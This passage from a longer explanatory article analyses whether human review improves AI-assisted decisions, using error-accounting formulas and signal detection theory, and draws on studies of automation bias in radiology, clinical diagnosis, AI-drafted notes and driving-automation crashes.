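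residual error = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them (2 percent) wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors corrects 120 and misses 80. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions, that adds 98 errors, for a total of 178. The review has then removed only 22 errors overall. If the reviewer catches only 30 percent of the errors, 140 remain and the same 98 are added. The total is then 238, which is 38 more than with no review.

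The formula assumes that a catch repairs the error and that a false override creates one. But a doctor may see that a tool's diagnosis is wrong and replace it with another wrong one, and a hospital that counts this as a catch will overstate *c*. A doctor who doubts a correct result may also order a second scan and then accept the original result, which takes time but leaves no error. The formula also treats *c* as fixed, although people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

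*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) does the same accounting in terms of accuracy, using an example in which a machine gets seven of ten decisions right and a person follows it seven times. The final score can be ten, eight, six or four out of ten, depending on which three outputs the person overrides. The number of overrides is therefore a poor guide to whether review works. The better reviewer in the example above objects 218 times, which is close to the actual number of errors, 200, but 98 of those objections are mistaken.

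### The break-even point

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer catches more than they create, which means that *pc* must be greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. The break-even catch rate is therefore:

*c* = *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If 2 percent of the system's outputs are wrong (*p*) and the reviewer overrides 1 percent of the right ones (*f*), the reviewer must correct more than 49 percent of the wrong outputs to reduce total errors. The reviewer must therefore be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

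Review becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. If the machine gets only 0.2 percent of decisions wrong, review reduces total errors only if the catch rate, *c*, is more than 499 times *f*, the share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils. Since *c* can't exceed 100 percent, *f* has to be below about 0.2 percent. In 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who caught every error but spoiled 1 percent of correct decisions would fix 20 errors and create about 100.

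Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit on overrides. If a machine is right 90 percent of the time, a person who overrides more than 20 percent of its outputs always makes the results worse, because only 10 percent of the outputs are wrong and more than half of the overrides must therefore change correct ones. For a machine with a 2 percent error rate, the limit is 4 percent.

In all these formulas, *p* is the error rate among the cases a person reviews. If the software could pick out 500 of the 10,000 cases, and those 500 contained half the errors, *p* would be 20 percent and the break-even catch rate would fall from 49 percent to 4 percent.

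### Some errors matter more than others

So far every error has counted the same. Weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse the conclusion about whether a human check helps. Let *M* be the harm from an average machine error and *F* the harm from an average false override. The break-even catch rate is the unweighted rate multiplied by *F*/*M*.

The weaker reviewer catches 60 errors and creates 98. Suppose the machine's errors are missed bleeds, and the reviewer's false overrides send healthy patients for another scan. If a missed bleed is as bad as ten needless scans, the review prevents harm equal to 600 needless scans and causes harm equal to 98. The review is now clearly worthwhile, and the break-even catch rate is 4.9 percent.

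Review can also increase total harm while reducing the number of errors. The stronger reviewer catches 120 errors and creates 98. Suppose the machine's errors are small overpayments, and the reviewer's false overrides stop food benefits for families who qualify. If one wrongly stopped benefit is as bad as two overpayments, the review prevents harm equal to 120 overpayments and causes harm equal to 196.

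The errors people catch may also be the less serious ones. In the emissions experiment from the previous section, participants caught far more slips, such as swapped digits, than errors of understanding. If errors of understanding do more damage, the overall catch rate overstates how much protection the review gives.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two reviewers work separately and each catches half the errors, they will likely both miss more than a quarter of them, because some errors are hard for everyone. The share would be a quarter (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) only if the errors one reviewer missed were no harder than average for the other.

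Suppose each reviewer catches 90 percent of the easy errors and 10 percent of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer then catches half of all errors. Two reviewers together miss 1 percent of the easy errors (0.1 × 0.1) and 81 percent of the hard ones (0.9 × 0.9), or 41 percent overall. A third reviewer would reduce this only to 36.5 percent. In general, the share of errors that two equally able reviewers both miss is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors, which here is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

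A second reviewer also overturns some correct decisions. Suppose either reviewer can override the machine, and each wrongly overturns a different 1 percent of its correct decisions. In the example of 10,000 decisions, the pair would miss 82 of the machine's errors and add 196 new ones, leaving 278 wrong decisions, compared with 198 for one reviewer alone. Requiring both to agree before an override would prevent most of the new errors, but the pair would then catch only 41 percent of the machine's errors.

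The same caution applies to combining a person with a machine. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person finds 80 percent of hazards and a weak AI finds 60 percent. Multiplying their miss rates, 20 and 40 percent, gives a joint failure rate of 8 percent. The paper notes that such gains depend on the two making largely unrelated errors. If the AI finds only hazards that the person also finds, the joint failure rate stays at 20 percent.

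There is good evidence that people and AI tend to get the same cases wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. It simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. The tiebreakers had never seen the AI's answer, so they can't have been deferring to it, and the cases that misled the AI must have tended to mislead people too.

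### When should a reviewer object?

A reviewer can raise their catch rate by objecting more often, but that also produces more false overrides. Signal detection theory therefore treats a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (sensitivity) separately from the level of suspicion at which they object (the criterion).

We can model the reviewer as feeling some amount of suspicion about each output. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If the reviewer lowers the criterion, *c* and *f* both rise. To raise *c* without raising *f*, the reviewer needs better sensitivity, which might come from more time, skill or information.

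The standard version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the usual formulas to people checking AI output:

*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

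criterion = −½[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For the reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and spoils 1 percent of correct decisions, *d′* is 0.25 + 2.33 = 2.58 and the criterion is 1.04. A criterion of zero lies midway between the two peaks, and a higher criterion means the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are. Before the reviewer looks at an output, the odds that it is wrong are *p*/(1 − *p*), or 1 to 49 when *p* is 2 percent. Suppose the reviewer then feels a level of suspicion that is *L* times as likely when an output is wrong as when it is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is wrong are now *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*). If a needless objection is as bad as a missed error, the reviewer should object only when those odds are better than even, so *L* must be greater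 than (1 − *p*)/*p*. This threshold is 49 when the error rate is 2 percent and 499 when it is 0.2 percent. A reviewer who expects few errors should therefore seldom object, and only to outputs that look very wrong.

With bell curves, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p*, divided by *d′*. This is 1.51 for the reviewer in the example, whose actual criterion of 1.04 means they object too readily. If missed errors are ten times as harmful as false overrides, *L* needs to reach only 4.9, and the reviewer should object much more often. The table compares three criteria for this reviewer over 10,000 decisions, with sensitivity unchanged.

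| Criterion | Errors caught | Errors created | Wrong after review | Harm if machine errors count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Best if all errors are equal | 83 | 25 | 142 | 1,195 |
| The original example | 120 | 98 | 178 | 898 |
| Best if machine errors are ten times worse | 150 | 278 | 328 | 778 |

A low catch rate isn't always a sign of carelessness, because the reviewer who leaves the fewest wrong decisions catches only 41 percent of the machine's errors. If the machine's error rate is 0.2 percent and all errors are equally bad, the same reviewer should catch only about 13 percent, and review would reduce 20 errors to about 18.

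### How people perform in experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

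The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination beat both, outscoring the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks that required choosing between set options, as most reviewers in hospitals and benefits offices do. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating content, though that gain could be due to chance.

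Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which an AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81 percent of bird images correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. The error rate fell from the AI's 27 percent to 10 percent, so people must have caught at least 63 percent of its errors. People classified 55 percent of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake alone and 69 percent with the AI. This was worse than the AI alone, so they created more errors than they caught. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which in signal detection terms means they have higher sensitivity.

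The AI systems in these experiments are now more than three years old. Better systems would outperform people on more of the tasks, and adding a person made results worse when the AI outperformed people. Reviewers in the experiments also had a fairly easy standard to meet. If an AI is wrong 27 percent of the time, a reviewer helps if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely. On the other hand, many participants were students or paid online workers, results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks researchers chose may not represent real jobs.

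Participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Participants received the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 papers.

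Human-AI combinations seemed to do better in studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence was tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, combinations did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did better by 0.30, although the plausible range included zero. No study compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so another difference between the studies may explain the gap. Feedback is also harder to provide at work, where a radiologist may learn the true diagnosis weeks later and a benefits specialist may never learn whether a family was wrongly refused.

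### When the machine is very reliable

When an AI is better than the person at a task, people with a highly accurate aid do better than people alone but worse than the aid would have done by itself. Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey describe this pattern in a 2025 paper, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article for a general audience that draws on the paper, reports the same pattern in baggage screening and face matching.

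In-Mind offers three explanations. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and just approving the machine's answer feels wrong. They underestimate the machine's accuracy even after seeing the statistics. They also dismiss advice from an AI more quickly than the same advice from a person. The last explanation is doubtful as a general rule, since Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite among ordinary people.

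Even without any of these motives, people can make a good machine's results worse by trusting their own judgement when it is less accurate than the machine's. The ten datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues studied suggest that this is common. In 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, but people switched to the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time. In another 13, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, and people kept their answer 80 percent of the time. Per 100 cases, they therefore avoided about 10 of the AI's errors but rejected about 14 of its correct answers. On these averages, they would have been right more often if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

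This can be consistent with the experiments on complacency, in which people objected too little. A reviewer who is poor at telling a machine's errors from its correct answers can miss most of the errors and still reject many of the correct answers. In the cases where people and the AI disagreed, these percentages imply a *d′* of about 0.4, compared with 2.58 for the reviewer in the worked example. With sensitivity that low, telling staff to be more sceptical or more trusting mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other.

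## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

Doctors know the task they are checking, so they should be better than most experimental volunteers at telling an AI tool's errors from its correct answers. The best-known test of this is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The system was simulated, which let the researchers decide when it would be wrong.

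For each mammogram, the radiologists chose a category on a standard scale called BI-RADS. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* explains. The AI suggested the right category for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It suggested the wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

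The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The table shows these results as catch rates and false-override rates.

| Experience | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions changed to a wrong category |
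|---|---|---|
| Least | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Most | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The least experienced group corrected wrong suggestions no more often than they changed right ones to wrong ones. They may have noticed more errors than they corrected, because someone who rejected a wrong category could still pick another wrong one. Even the most experienced readers gained little by disagreeing with the AI. On these averages, they corrected five or six of the 12 wrong suggestions and changed about five of the 28 right ones to wrong ones.

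Because the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, the 60-point gap for the least experienced readers includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the AI's errors were far more common than those of tools now in clinical use.

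The experiment's high error rate exaggerates the total loss of accuracy. A 60-point loss on 30 percent of scans lowers overall accuracy by 18 points, but the same loss on 2 percent of scans lowers it by only 1.2. The experiment may still understate how often a radiologist would follow any particular error, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. A radiologist who has seen thousands of good suggestions might follow the next bad one more readily.

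### What the same doctors do without AI

Measuring the AI's influence requires readings of the same cases without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without the AI. For scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23 percent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the exact values are uncertain.

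Experience gave less protection when the AI missed something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 false negatives and 14 false positives from the AI, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. (In medicine, sensitivity means the share of real cases found, which is not the same as the *d′* of signal detection theory.)

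AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* also reports that readers made fewer fixations and had shorter gazes when the AI had wrongly given no warning. This fits the attention theory of complacency. An expert can inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but no mark draws the expert's attention to a cancer the AI missed. Checking the AI's marks may also take time. Cases with four or more marks, right or wrong, took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

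A person and an AI can also miss the same cancer because it is hard to see. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, used an AI as the first reader and a radiologist as the second. In 1,760 readings, the radiologists missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, and it had correctly flagged the other 13, but the radiologists saw the flags and dismissed them. The 32 shared misses could be errors of omission, but the radiologists would probably have missed some of those cancers without the AI too.

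### A small pull towards the machine's answer

A study of pathologists reported much lower figures, partly because it counted something different. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

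The AI improved overall performance, but the study also found an automation bias rate of 7 percent, counting only cases in which an expert was right alone and then gave a wrong answer after inaccurate AI advice. The figures for Dratsch's radiologists include every wrong answer given after wrong advice, even if the radiologist would have been wrong anyway. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Even the 7 percent may slightly overstate the AI's effect, because people who repeat an estimate two weeks later sometimes change it without any advice.

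The study also measured anchoring, which is giving too much weight to a piece of information because it came first or stood out. A common measure is the weight of advice:

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, the AI suggests 60 percent and the final answer is 50 percent, the weight *w* is 0.5. The weight is zero if the pathologist ignores the advice and one if they adopt it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate.

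That can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates is sensible if they are equally good. The habit that spreads the AI's errors also explains much of the AI's benefit. The effects of time pressure are more worrying, because experts relied more on the AI and their errors took them further from the truth, though they didn't make automation errors more often. More experienced experts, and those more confident in their unaided answers, relied on the AI less.

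### Advice from language models

A language model can support a diagnosis with a fluent argument, which may be harder to check than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

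The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult advice in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors on three of the six cases. All of them could also use conventional references, and opening the AI's advice was optional. About 70 percent opened it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

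Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with normal advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with faulty advice 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. If these averages cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the gap between the groups on the other three was about twice as large.

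Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong AI advice after a 20-hour course. The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether faulty advice was worse than none.

Clinicians may also be misled by wrong advice from humans. Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

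Clinicians who appear to follow wrong AI advice sometimes agree with it by coincidence, as a simulation of family medicine shows. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

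When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it an estimated 55.8 percent of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8 percent if it was hidden. Doctors would therefore probably have made most of the matching diagnoses anyway, because the AI's wrong suggestion was also plausible to them. Seeing the suggestion may explain the 17-percentage-point difference, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

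Overall, the doctors did better with the AI, including the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations, compared with 62.3 percent without it. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations. The comparison also favoured the AI because doctors working without it couldn't look anything up, although they could in a real clinic.

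Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Their median score was 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. By contrast, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found clear gains when 50 physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain and then received GPT-4's help. Average accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent when the patient was a white man and from 63 to 80 percent when the patient was a Black woman. The researchers showed every physician a prepared answer to two of the four questions, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of the 2024 trial. The study used one case and had no group that reconsidered its answers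 without AI.

### When the advice is plainly dangerous

Doctors caught far more errors in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated mannequins simulating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while an experimenter played the nurse. After assessing each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI, and could revise their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

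Each physician treated six patients, and the recommendation was unsafe for two of them. The physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting those who asked for a senior opinion. The nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change their minds, and succeeded only 5 percent of the time.

Several features of the study made these errors easier to catch than those in the mammography experiment. The researchers defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose, and acknowledged that this may have inflated the stopping rate. The physicians had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on patients in real time. They had also committed to their own doses before seeing the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with. Making people answer first is one proposed remedy for automation bias.

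The physicians also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. If a needless stop did as much harm as a missed unsafe dose, their review would reduce total harm only when more than about 26 percent of the recommendations were unsafe. In a real ward, the doctor usually just gives a different reasonable dose after a needless stop, so the review would be worthwhile even if far fewer recommendations were unsafe.

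Eye-tracking, which worked for half the physicians, showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. This suggests they probably detected the problem by recognising an implausible dose from what they already knew. That would be less useful against an error that looks reasonable.

### Why a large trial found a benefit

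A trial with real patients gave a much more favourable result. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the system estimated the risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the rest. About 90 percent of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

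The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They are a good test for errors of omission because a more careful reader would have found some of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

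ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented this as a 12 percent reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show only that the AI arm was not more than 20 percent worse. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so the AI arm narrowly passed. The evidence of improvement is stronger for sensitivity, which was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both arms.

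This is consistent with the laboratory studies because they measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured the overall result. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and a reader without AI would find 71 of the cancers. An AI flags 80 of the 100 cancers, and readers act on 90 percent of those flags and so find 72. Of the 20 cancers the AI misses, readers find only 39 percent, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, or about 8. The total is 80, nine more than without AI.

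In this example, a reader without AI would have found about 14 of the 20 cancers the AI didn't flag, so about six women lose a diagnosis they would otherwise have had, while about 15 others gain one. A trial can therefore show a clear benefit even if automation bias is strong, provided the AI is right often enough.

MASAI, the Swedish trial, also gave its radiologists a different task from the one in most experiments. In Dratsch's study, radiologists had to give every AI suggestion equal attention. In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, and the AI directed second readings to the scans it rated most likely to show cancer.

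The mix of cases in laboratory tests may matter too. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the mammograms showed cancer. With AI, readers' sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 percent, but their specificity rose from 67 to 86 percent. Readers who see that many cancers may become quick to suspect another, and the AI may have made them more cautious about doing so. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the AI's flags could instead make readers quicker to suspect it.

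MASAI doesn't show how often Swedish radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong. It also tested one AI system in one country and, as Sánchez notes, didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. But AI has also improved detection outside Sweden. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with about the same share of women called back. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell.

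### An alarm that missed most cases

AI doesn't always have an accuracy advantage large enough to outweigh the harm from its errors. The standard example is the Epic Sepsis Model, an older system that calculated a patient's risk of sepsis from hospital records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before any independent evaluation. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays.

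Sánchez recounts that the sepsis model's area under the curve was 0.63. Given one randomly chosen patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At the alert threshold, it flagged 33 percent of patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

These rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged about 22 of those and missed 44, while raising about 160 false alarms. Staff had reason to ignore alerts, because seven in eight were false, but they also had reason not to take the lack of an alert as reassurance, because the model missed two in three cases. A nurse who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out either figure. The study measured only the model's accuracy, so it can't show how many patients came to harm because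 someone waited for an alert.

One of the few estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong computer advice in real care comes from ordinary automation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases patients were given unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The finding probably applies to AI that reads tracings, because the doctor's task is the same, though the rate will depend on how hard the errors are to spot.

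### What happens when the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI that marks adenomas on the video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one trial and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI, either in the three months before the centres introduced it or in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

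Sánchez calls this an early signal, not proof. The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so changes in the patients, the season or the clinics could explain some of the fall. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

Even if AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may have searched less actively because they were used to AI pointing things out, rather than because they had lost skill. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. A study could test this by checking whether detection recovers after a few weeks without AI. If it recovers quickly, habit is the likelier cause, and regular sessions without AI might prevent the decline.

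How much the effect matters to patients depends on how often doctors work without the AI. If it is always on, the 9-to-14-point gain in the trials matters more than a 6-point loss without it. The loss matters when the system fails, when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it, or when the AI misses an adenoma and only the doctor can catch it.

### Errors in AI-written notes

When software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, doctors have to check the draft against their memory of the conversation, often at the end of a busy clinic. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Elham Asgari and colleagues, several of whom worked for a company that makes such software, had clinicians review 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. The clinicians found invented or unsupported content in 1.47 percent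 of the sentences, and the omission rate was 3.45 percent.

At an error rate of 1.47 percent per sentence, about 36 percent of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one error if errors were spread at random. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. Better prompts reduced the number of serious errors in the study, and newer models may do better still.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively or consistently. Omissions are probably harder to catch than other errors, because a doctor has to remember a missing allergy without a reminder in the text.

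Some evidence suggests that doctors don't simply adopt what a model writes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, researchers did little better than chance at telling which notes came from doctors who had received a chatbot's help. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. However, the doctors in that trial wrote their own notes. A doctor who signs a finished draft can leave an error in place by doing nothing, and the next doctor to read it may not notice the error because they weren't at the appointment.

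## What have crashes shown about drivers and pilots who supervise automation?

A driver who supervises a car may have only a few seconds to catch an error, while a doctor who misses one in an AI-drafted note may still have days to find it. Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that never needs a driver). Some Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel, but others, such as Ford's BlueCruise, allow hands-free driving on mapped highways. These cars use AI to recognise lanes and vehicles in camera images, though much of their other software follows fixed rules.

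### How long people need to take over

In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automation and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. Most of these studies put drivers under time pressure. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton removed that pressure in a 2017 simulator study, the median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest took nearly 26 seconds.

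At 70 mph, a car travels about 280 feet in 2.7 seconds and 630 feet in 6.1 seconds, and the driver still has to brake or steer after that. These experiments also typically gave drivers an alert. If the car fails without one, the driver must notice the hazard and then realise that the car isn't responding to it. That can be hard to tell, because a car that will brake late behaves at first like one that won't brake at all.

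### Tempe and Tesla

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber was developing a fully automated car, but the employee behind the wheel had much the same job as a Level 2 driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each change discarded the record of her movement, so the software didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

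Uber had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking to reduce false alarms, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had previously put two employees in each car.

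In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the car drove into the side of a truck crossing the road. Autopilot monitored the driver's engagement by measuring force on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later examined nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). In 59 of the crashes NHTSA examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate.

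Not every crash involving Autopilot is a failure of supervision. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas case in which the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### The BlueCruise crashes

The most detailed public account of this problem is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (HIR-26-02, 2026). It covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary vehicle at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

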